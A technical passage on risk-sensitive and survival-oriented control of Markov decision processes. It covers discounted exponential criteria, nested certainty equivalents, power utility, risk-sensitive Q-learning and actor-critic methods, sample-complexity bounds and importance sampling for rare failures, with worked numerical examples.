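With a discount factor β below 1, the total cost is C = c_0 + βc_1 + β²c_2 + …, and the exponential criterion treats a cost at time t as if the risk-sensitivity parameter were θβ^t. To see this, write C = c_0 + βC′, where C′ is the discounted cost as seen from time 1. Then exp(θC) = exp(θc_0) exp(θβC′), so the remaining problem has parameter θβ instead of θ. If W(x; θ) is the lowest value of the criterion from state x,

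W(x; θ) = min over u of [ c(x, u) + (1/θ) log Σ_y p(y | x, u) exp(θβW(y; θβ)) ].

*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same recursion for a finite horizon, where the best action depends only on the state and the time. For an infinite horizon, *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (Jaquette, 1976) proved that optimal policies exist but need not be stationary, meaning that the best policy can change with time even though the process does not. Chung and Sobel (1987) gave optimality equations for this problem.

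The machine from earlier sections shows the effect. Running it fast costs 1 per period, with a 2% chance that it needs a repair costing 60, and running it carefully costs 3. Suppose that β = 0.9 and the owner starts with θ = 0.05. Careful running is better while the current parameter, 0.05 × 0.9^t, is above about 0.024. It falls below this level at t = 7, so the owner should run the machine carefully for seven periods and fast from then on.

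| Policy | Exponential criterion for the discounted cost |
|---|---|
| Always fast | 33.0 |
| Always careful | 30.0 |
| Careful for seven periods, then fast | 27.5 |

The fading makes sense if the owner cares about the present value of all costs. A repair in 20 periods has a present value of only 7, and an owner who is averse to large losses has little reason to fear a small one. But the plan is time-consistent only if the owner lowers θ as planned. An owner who starts afresh with θ = 0.05 every period will always plan to run the machine fast in seven periods but will run it carefully forever, with a value of 30 instead of 27.5.

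*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) notes that there has been relatively little research on the discounted problem, and looks for the best stationary policy. In this example, restricting the search to stationary policies also raises the value from 27.5 to 30.

Zhang and colleagues compute policies that may change with time. They store a value for each state only at the levels θ, θβ, θβ² and so on up to θβ^N. At the last level they assume the highest possible cost M in every later period, and then work backwards. For θ above 0, the error in the expected exponential is less than

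exp(θM/(1−β)) × [exp(θβ^N M/(1−β)) − 1],

and for θ below 0 it is less than 1 − exp(θβ^N M/(1−β)). The number of levels needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. After the first N periods the controller can use any stationary rule and stay within the permitted error. They prove similar guarantees for linear programming and for policy iteration, whose error bound needs about twice as many rounds.

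Zhang and colleagues have not tested the methods numerically. Their bound for θ above 0 can be very loose. For the machine, M is 60 and the bound's first factor is exp(30), or about 10 trillion, so it takes 361 levels to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 in the expected exponential. Measuring the error in units of cost gives a tighter bound. Assuming the highest cost after period N adds at most β^N M/(1−β) to the total on any trajectory, so it can't raise the certainty equivalent by more than that. An error of 0.01 in the exponential corresponds to about 0.05 in cost here, and 90 levels are enough to guarantee that.

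A survival maximiser should not discount the hazard in this way. With a hazard of 0.1 in every period and β = 0.9, the discounted hazard adds up to 1, and exp(−1) is 0.37, but the process is certain to fail eventually. This 0.37 would be a survival probability only if the hazard fell by 10% each period. If the discounting instead represents a probability of 0.1 that the task ends after each period, the chance of surviving to the end of the task is 0.49. The controller can maximise this chance with a stationary policy, using the recursion for discounting as mortality with a reward of 1 − β per period.

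### Nesting certainty equivalents

Another criterion, which goes back to work by Porteus in 1975, keeps the same θ at every step:

W(x) = min over u of [ c(x, u) + β (1/θ) log Σ_y p(y | x, u) exp(θW(y)) ].

The controller takes the certainty equivalent of the next period's value, discounts it, and adds the present cost. If two guesses for W differ by at most d in every state, their certainty equivalents also differ by at most d, and discounting reduces that bound to βd. Repeating the calculation therefore leads to a single solution, and the best action in each state is the same at all times. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz point out that applying the risk measure recursively guarantees the principle of optimality and stationary optimal policies.

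Under this criterion, the owner runs the machine carefully forever if θ is above about 0.022, and fast forever otherwise. An owner with θ = 0.05 therefore never switches to running it fast.

Without discounting, the nested criterion equals the exponential criterion for the total cost. With discounting, it is not the certainty equivalent of any total, and it depends on when the controller learns the outcome. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the controller must pay 100 or nothing at time 2, with β = 0.9 and θ = 0.02. If the controller learns the result at time 1, the nested value at time 0 is 56.7. If it learns the result only at time 2, the value is 58.1. The controller would therefore pay up to 1.4 at time 0 to learn the result early, even if it could not act on it. Under the exponential criterion for the discounted total, the value is 55.4 in both cases.

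The choice between the criterion for the total and the nested criterion depends on what discounting represents. If the controller can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate, final wealth depends on the present value of all costs, so the criterion for the total is the natural one. The nested criterion suits an organisation that wants to treat a given gamble the same way whenever it arises, for example because each year's managers answer for that year's risks. It is also simpler to compute and explain, since the policy never changes.

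### Power utility over long horizons

The power function U(C) = C^a is another alternative to the exponential. When C is a cost, the function represents risk aversion if a > 1. In that case the coefficient of risk aversion, (a − 1)/C, falls as costs accumulate.

For rewards, a power utility with exponent a between 0 and 1 is risk-averse, and sometimes the recursion is very simple. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* considers a gambler who maximises the expected value of a power of final wealth over a fixed number of rounds. Present wealth is the running total, so no extra state is needed, and the best fraction of wealth to stake is the same in every round and at every level of wealth. With a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet and a = ½, the gambler should stake 38% of current wealth.

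Over a long horizon, however, the effect of this kind of risk aversion can disappear. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* proves that for *a* ≥ 1, and under conditions that keep the process returning to the same states, the lowest certainty equivalent per period equals the lowest mean cost per period. The case *a* < 1 remained open.

The reason is that a power function allows division by the horizon T inside the expectation:

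(1/T) (E[C^a])^(1/a) = (E[(C/T)^a])^(1/a).

If the average cost C/T converges to its mean, so does the right-hand side. The exponential lacks this property and continues to give weight to unlikely trajectories whose costs stay far above average.

For example, suppose each period costs 0 or 2, decided by a fresh coin toss. For a = 2 the certainty equivalent per period is √(1 + 1/T), which is 1.41 for one period and 1.005 for 100. Under the exponential criterion with θ = 1 it is 1.43 for every horizon. A power function is therefore unsuitable for a controller who wants to remain cautious about such a process over a long horizon. If a single toss at the start decides the cost of every period, the average does not converge to its mean, and the value for a = 2 is 1.41 for every horizon.

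## Learning risk-sensitive and survival policies from samples, 2001 to 2026

The recursions for survival and for the exponential criterion use the transition probabilities p(y | x, u), which are often unknown. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, records what happens, and uses the record to improve its policy. Some methods need only data from one continuing run of the process. Others need a simulator that can start from any state, and a few still require the transition probabilities and use simulation to reduce computation.

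### Q-learning with products instead of sums

Ordinary Q-learning stores a number Q(x, u) for each state and action, which estimates the cost of taking u in x and acting optimally afterwards. When the controller takes u in x and arrives in y, it moves this number a small step towards a new estimate. For the long-run average cost, one version of the update is

Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + a [ c(x, u) + min over v of Q(y, v) − Q(x_0, u_0) − Q(x, u) ],

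where a is the step size and (x_0, u_0) is a fixed reference pair. Subtracting the reference value stops the numbers from growing without limit, and this value settles at the average cost. The controller doesn't need p, because next states turn up in proportion to their probabilities and many small steps average over them.

Borkar (2002), in *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control*, gave the counterpart for the exponential criterion. Multiplication replaces addition, and division replaces subtraction of the reference value:

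Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + a [ exp(θc(x, u)) min over v of Q(y, v) / Q(x_0, u_0) − Q(x, u) ].

The reference value now converges to the eigenvalue λ, so the criterion per period is (1/θ) log λ. Borkar proved that the estimates converge with probability one for finite chains. To learn the slowest decay of the survival probability, the controller would use exp(−h) as the factor and maximize over v.

### Rare trajectories and the bias of the logarithm

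Convergence can be very slow because a few rare trajectories may dominate the average of an exponential. At θ = 0.001, a 1% chance of losing 10,000 has a criterion of 5,399. The exponential exp(θC) is about 22,000 after a loss and 1 otherwise, so 1% of the trajectories contribute 99.6% of the mean. A controller that observes 100 trajectories has a 37% chance of seeing no loss, in which case its estimate is 0. The estimate is 5,399 if it sees one loss and 6,090 if it sees two.

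Over many such experiments, the estimate averages about 3,640, which is far too low. The sample mean of exp(θC) is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. Samples without a loss therefore lower the average estimate more than samples with extra losses raise it.

A controller that applied the logarithmic recursion to one observed next state at a time would lose its risk aversion. Because (1/θ) log exp(θW(y)) = W(y), it would learn the ordinary mean, whatever the value of θ.

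*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* gives two ways around this for the nested discounted criterion, which keeps θ the same at every step. One algorithm stores the exponential X = exp(θQ/β) and takes logarithms only at the end. In terms of costs, its update is

X(x, u) ← X(x, u) + a [ exp(θc(x, u)/β) (min over v of X(y, v))^β − X(x, u) ].

The other algorithm keeps Q in units of cost. It quickly updates a separate average of the exponential inside the logarithm and slowly moves Q towards the value that this average implies. Both algorithms converge with probability one.

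In the paper's example, a controller can take a safe action with a reward of 0 or a risky action with a reward of 1. Each time it takes the risky action, it has a 1% chance of falling into a state where the reward is −10 in every later period. With β = 0.9, an ordinary controller takes the risk. A risk-sensitive controller with θ = 0.1 should play safe, because the risky action has a value of −47.6 and the safe one has a value of 0. But if it has to learn the odds by trying the risky action, there is again a 37% chance that it will see no disaster in 100 tries.

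In *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026) proved that the error of both algorithms falls as 1/√n after n updates, apart from logarithmic factors. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes roughly a hundred times as many updates. They also tested the algorithms on a 4-by-12 grid with a cliff along one side, where the penalty was 30 for a fall and 1 for each step. With θ = 0.0001, the simpler algorithm behaved much like ordinary Q-learning, which favoured the short route beside the cliff. With θ = 10, both algorithms favoured routes further from the cliff.

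The proof does not explain the success at θ = 10. It relies on each update multiplying the error, on average, by a factor below 1. With the settings of the cliff test, this factor is about 0.90 at θ = 0.0001, but at θ = 10 it is below 1 by only about exp(−6000). In the version of the theorem for updating all states at once, the permitted step sizes are a constant divided by the number of updates, and at θ = 10 that constant would have about 2,600 digits.

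Another limitation is that the nested criterion can rank stationary policies differently from the certainty equivalent of the discounted total. Naskar and colleagues cite a bound for processes that always end and have non-negative rewards. If such a process ends within K periods on average under every stationary policy, the optimal values of the two expected exponentials differ by at most K(1−β).

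### Policy gradients and actor-critic methods

A table of Q-values becomes impractical when there are many states. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that improves the objective. Actor-critic methods also learn a value function, the critic, to guide these adjustments. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Risk Sensitive Cost* (2025) describes an early, table-based actor-critic method for the exponential criterion. *A Learning Algorithm for Risk-Sensitive Cost* replaced the table of values with a weighted sum of chosen features and proved convergence.

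Estimating the criterion is hard even when the policy is fixed. Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues (2022), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP*, consider a process that keeps returning to some state. Let Λ be an estimate of log λ. Between two visits to the state, the process accumulates a cost C over τ periods. If Λ is correct, then

E[exp(θC − Λτ)] = 1.

An algorithm can therefore raise Λ when the exponential exceeds 1 and lower it otherwise, but a single update may have infinite variance. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each period costs 0 or 1, and the algorithm updates Λ whenever a period costs 0. The variance is infinite for θ above 0.88, even when Λ is correct, because a long run of periods that cost 1 produces a very large exponential.

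Moharrami and colleagues cap the exponential and raise the cap slowly as the step sizes shrink. They prove that the estimate then converges to the right value. They also use a smooth version of the cap to compute policy gradients.

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) described a learner that gives more weight to outcomes that fall short of its predictions than to outcomes that exceed them. This has some of the same effects as exponential utility, but it uses no exponentials and optimises a different objective.

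With neural networks, the exponential can also exceed the range of the computer's arithmetic. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can't hold exp(89), and exp(−104) rounds to zero. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) developed policy gradient and actor-critic methods for the exponential criterion. The critic in this work learns the exponential directly, and *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) found that such a critic can become unstable.

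Their remedy is a network that outputs the logarithm of the exponential. If the output is x and the logarithm of its target is y, the size of each update depends on

exp(x) [exp(x) − exp(y)] = exp(x + max(x, y)) × f,

where f is always between −1 and 1. Only the first factor can become extreme, so they subtract a constant from its exponent and limit very large values. This keeps the numbers in range, though a few observations can still dominate an update.

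On a simulated pole-balancing task, the new critic learned optimal policies for all four values of θ that Granados and Pacheco tried, whereas learning the exponential directly worked for only one. They also tested the full algorithm on three simulated robots, each with a region where random noise was added to the reward. The algorithm learned to avoid the noisy regions and outperformed the earlier actor-critic method on all three robots. Because the noise was normally distributed with mean zero, these tests measure whether the robot avoids variance, which is much easier to observe than a rare disaster. Granados and Pacheco say that their method may still be unstable in some settings and that θ has to be tuned for each task.

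### How many samples are necessary?

Suppose an event with probability p adds L to the total cost. The event adds roughly p exp(θL) to the expected exponential of the cost, so it matters once p is around exp(−θL). At θ = 0.001 and L = 10,000, an event with a probability of 1 in 22,000 raises the criterion by about 693. A controller sees such an event on average once in about 22,000 episodes, and no learning method can avoid this if episodes are its only source of information.

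The same exponential appears in bounds on regret, the total shortfall during learning compared with the optimal policy. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, Fei and co-authors proved in 2020 that the regret of their algorithms grows as the square root of the number of steps, multiplied by a factor exponential in |θ|H². They also proved that any algorithm with square-root regret has a factor exponential in |θ|H. In 2021 they reduced the exponent in their upper bound to order |θ|H.

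For the nested criterion with discounting, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, study a simple method. It uses a simulator to try every action in every state equally often, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and solves the resulting problem. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of samples that suffices to learn the values to within ε is

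SA exp(|θ|/(1−β)) / [ε²θ²(1−β)²],

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and rewards are between 0 and 1. The previous best bound had 2|θ| in the exponent. At β = 0.99 and θ = 0.1, the change reduces the exponential factor from 485 million to 22,000.

This result, from October 2026, has the same exponential factor as the known lower bound, but the two still differ by a factor of 1/(1−β)², or 10,000 in this example. With 10 states, 10 actions and ε = 1, the formula gives about 2 trillion samples, compared with about 100 million for the ordinary discounted mean. Guaranteeing a good policy, and not only accurate values, can take even more samples.

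If experiments are too dangerous or expensive, the controller may have only a fixed dataset to learn from. In *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (November 2026), Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi propose a method that penalises actions with few records. The number of records it needs also depends on how well the data cover the actions an optimal policy would take. They prove that the exponential factor is again unavoidable in the worst case.

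The upper and lower bounds are still far apart in other respects. Let d be the smallest discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends in any state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound is 1/(d(1−β)) times the lower bound. With S states, d is at most 1/S because the shares add up to 1, so for 10 states and β = 0.99 this factor is at least 1,000.

Planning only for the states the controller is likely to meet also reduces the number of samples. Monte Carlo tree search simulates possible futures from the current state and runs more simulations of the actions that look promising. Santos and colleagues replace the mean cost at each branching point with the exponential criterion and prove that the estimate for the current state converges to the optimal value.

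They tested the method on a simulated robot that packs groceries and may crush or spill them. Over 500 episodes, the robot had 40 accidents at θ = 1 and 7 at θ = 25. With their adaptation of an earlier search method, which has no such proof, it had 40 and 5, so the test does not show that the new method is better in practice.

The convergence rate also doesn't explain the low number of accidents. The error bound for each choice contains the factor exp(2θR), where R is the largest possible cost. Even with R = 1, this factor is exp(50) at θ = 25, and the robot used only 5,000 simulated trajectories.

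### Learning to survive

Maximising survival to a fixed time avoids some of these difficulties. The outcome of each episode is 1 for survival or 0 for failure, so nothing can overflow, and the fraction of episodes that end in survival is an unbiased estimate. The controller can use an ordinary Q-learning update,

Q_t(x, u) ← Q_t(x, u) + a [ I(y) max over v of Q_{t+1}(y, v) − Q_t(x, u) ],

where I(y) is 1 if y is safe and 0 if it is not.

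A small risk of failure takes many episodes to measure. If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1−p)^n, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n. After n episodes without failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 3/n.

| Risk to rule out | Episodes needed with no failures | Episodes needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
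| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

These figures apply to a single fixed policy. Episodes from earlier stages of learning don't count, because the controller was following different policies then. Choosing a policy by its test record can also be misleading. Suppose engineers test 100 policies for 1,000 episodes each, and every policy has a true risk of 0.3% per episode. About five will have a perfect record by luck, and choosing one of those five doesn't make the system any safer.

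Measuring the hazard directly can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed for learning. If a sensor shows that the hazard in a state is 0.001, the controller can use the factor exp(−0.001) at once, instead of estimating it from failures that occur about once every thousand periods. The accuracy of the result then depends on the model that converts the sensor's reading into a hazard.

### Making failures common

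Tilted sampling, usually known as importance sampling, changes the probabilities in a simulation so that failures happen often, and corrects for the change afterwards. Let P_0 be the original distribution of trajectories and Q the tilted one. For a failure event F,

P_0(F) = E_Q[ 1_F × dP_0/dQ ],

where 1_F is 1 if the trajectory fails and 0 otherwise. Each simulated failure counts in proportion to how likely its trajectory is under P_0 compared with Q.

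For example, suppose that a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails independently with probability 0.01, so the probability of disaster is one in a million. If the simulation raises each of the three probabilities to ½, one run in eight ends in disaster on average, and each disaster has a weight of 0.02³, or 0.000008. A thousand runs estimate the probability of disaster with a standard error of about 8%. Simulation with the original probabilities would need about 140 million runs for the same precision.

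The ideal tilt multiplies each transition probability p(y | x) by the probability of eventual failure from y, divided by that from x. Every run then fails and has the same weight, so the estimate has no error. But computing this tilt requires the failure probabilities that the simulation is meant to estimate. *Adaptive Importance Sampling Technique for Markov Chains Using Stochastic Approximation* therefore presents a method that learns an approximation to the ideal tilt during the simulation. The method performed well in experiments on simple queues.

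A poorly chosen tilt can be worse than none. *Fast simulation of Markov chains with small transition probabilities* warns that the variance can become infinite if a system often repeats a cycle of states before it fails. For example, suppose a system repeats the cycle with probability 0.9, and the tilt lowers this to 0.5 to reach failures sooner. Each repetition then multiplies a run's weight by 1.8. The contribution of runs with k repetitions to the mean squared weight grows as 1.62^k, so the variance is infinite. Keeping the tilted probability above 0.81 would prevent this. Dupuis and Wang report that fixed tilts work badly in many situations, and prove that tilts that respond to the run so far can be close to optimal for very rare events.

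### The 2006 algorithm for control during rare events

Borkar, Juneja and Kherani (2003), in *Performance Analysis Conditioned on Rare Events*, showed how to learn the tilt for a long-run rare event under a fixed policy. Bhatnagar, Borkar and Akarapu (2006), in *A Simulation-Based Algorithm for Ergodic Control of Markov Chains*, added a search for the best policy. In their problem, the rare event is that the long-run average of some quantity g reaches a level α above its usual mean. For instance, g could be 1 when a communication link is overloaded and 0 otherwise. The tilted transition probabilities are

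exp(ζg(x)) p(y | x) V(y) / [ρV(x)],

where ρ and V are the eigenvalue and eigenvector of the matrix with entries exp(ζg(x)) p(y | x), and ζ sets the strength of the tilt.

The algorithm runs three processes at different speeds:

1. The fastest simulates the tilted chain and updates V, with weights that correct for the tilt.
2. A slower one raises ζ if the average of g in the simulation is below α, and lowers it if the average is above α.
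3. The slowest makes small changes to the policy and keeps those that reduce the average cost under the tilted chain.

Bhatnagar and colleagues tested it on a network with two routes, each with room for 10 flows of traffic. The rare event was the second route having more than 7 flows for at least a quarter of 50 time slots. Its probability under the final policy was about 5.8 in 10 million. With a looser accuracy setting, learning the tilt and estimating this probability to within about 5% took 2.8 billion simulated transitions. Direct simulation would have needed about 130 billion, nearly 50 times as many.

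The algorithm minimises the damage given that a failure happens, not the probability of failure. That is a sensible aim when the controller can't prevent the failure. But if one policy fails in 1% of runs and causes damage of 100 when it fails, and another fails in 10% and causes damage of 50, the algorithm would favour the second. To maximise survival, the controller would instead use tilted sampling to estimate each policy's failure probability and choose the policy with the lowest one.

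The algorithm must also store the transition probabilities to tilt them and compute the weights, so it cannot be used for very large state spaces. In general, tilted sampling requires computing how likely each simulated trajectory was under the original distribution. If a simulator takes random inputs with known probabilities, such as gusts of wind, engineers can tilt those inputs without knowing the transition probabilities of the whole system.

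Tilting makes failures common, so it is suitable only for simulations or for tests in which failure is harmless. Its estimates can therefore miss causes of failure that the simulator leaves out. If a simulation gives a risk of 5.8 in 10 million, but the real system can also fail in an unmodelled way with probability 0.1%, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 1,700. More simulation cannot reveal the error, and ruling out such a failure by direct testing would take about 3,000 failure-free trials of the real system.
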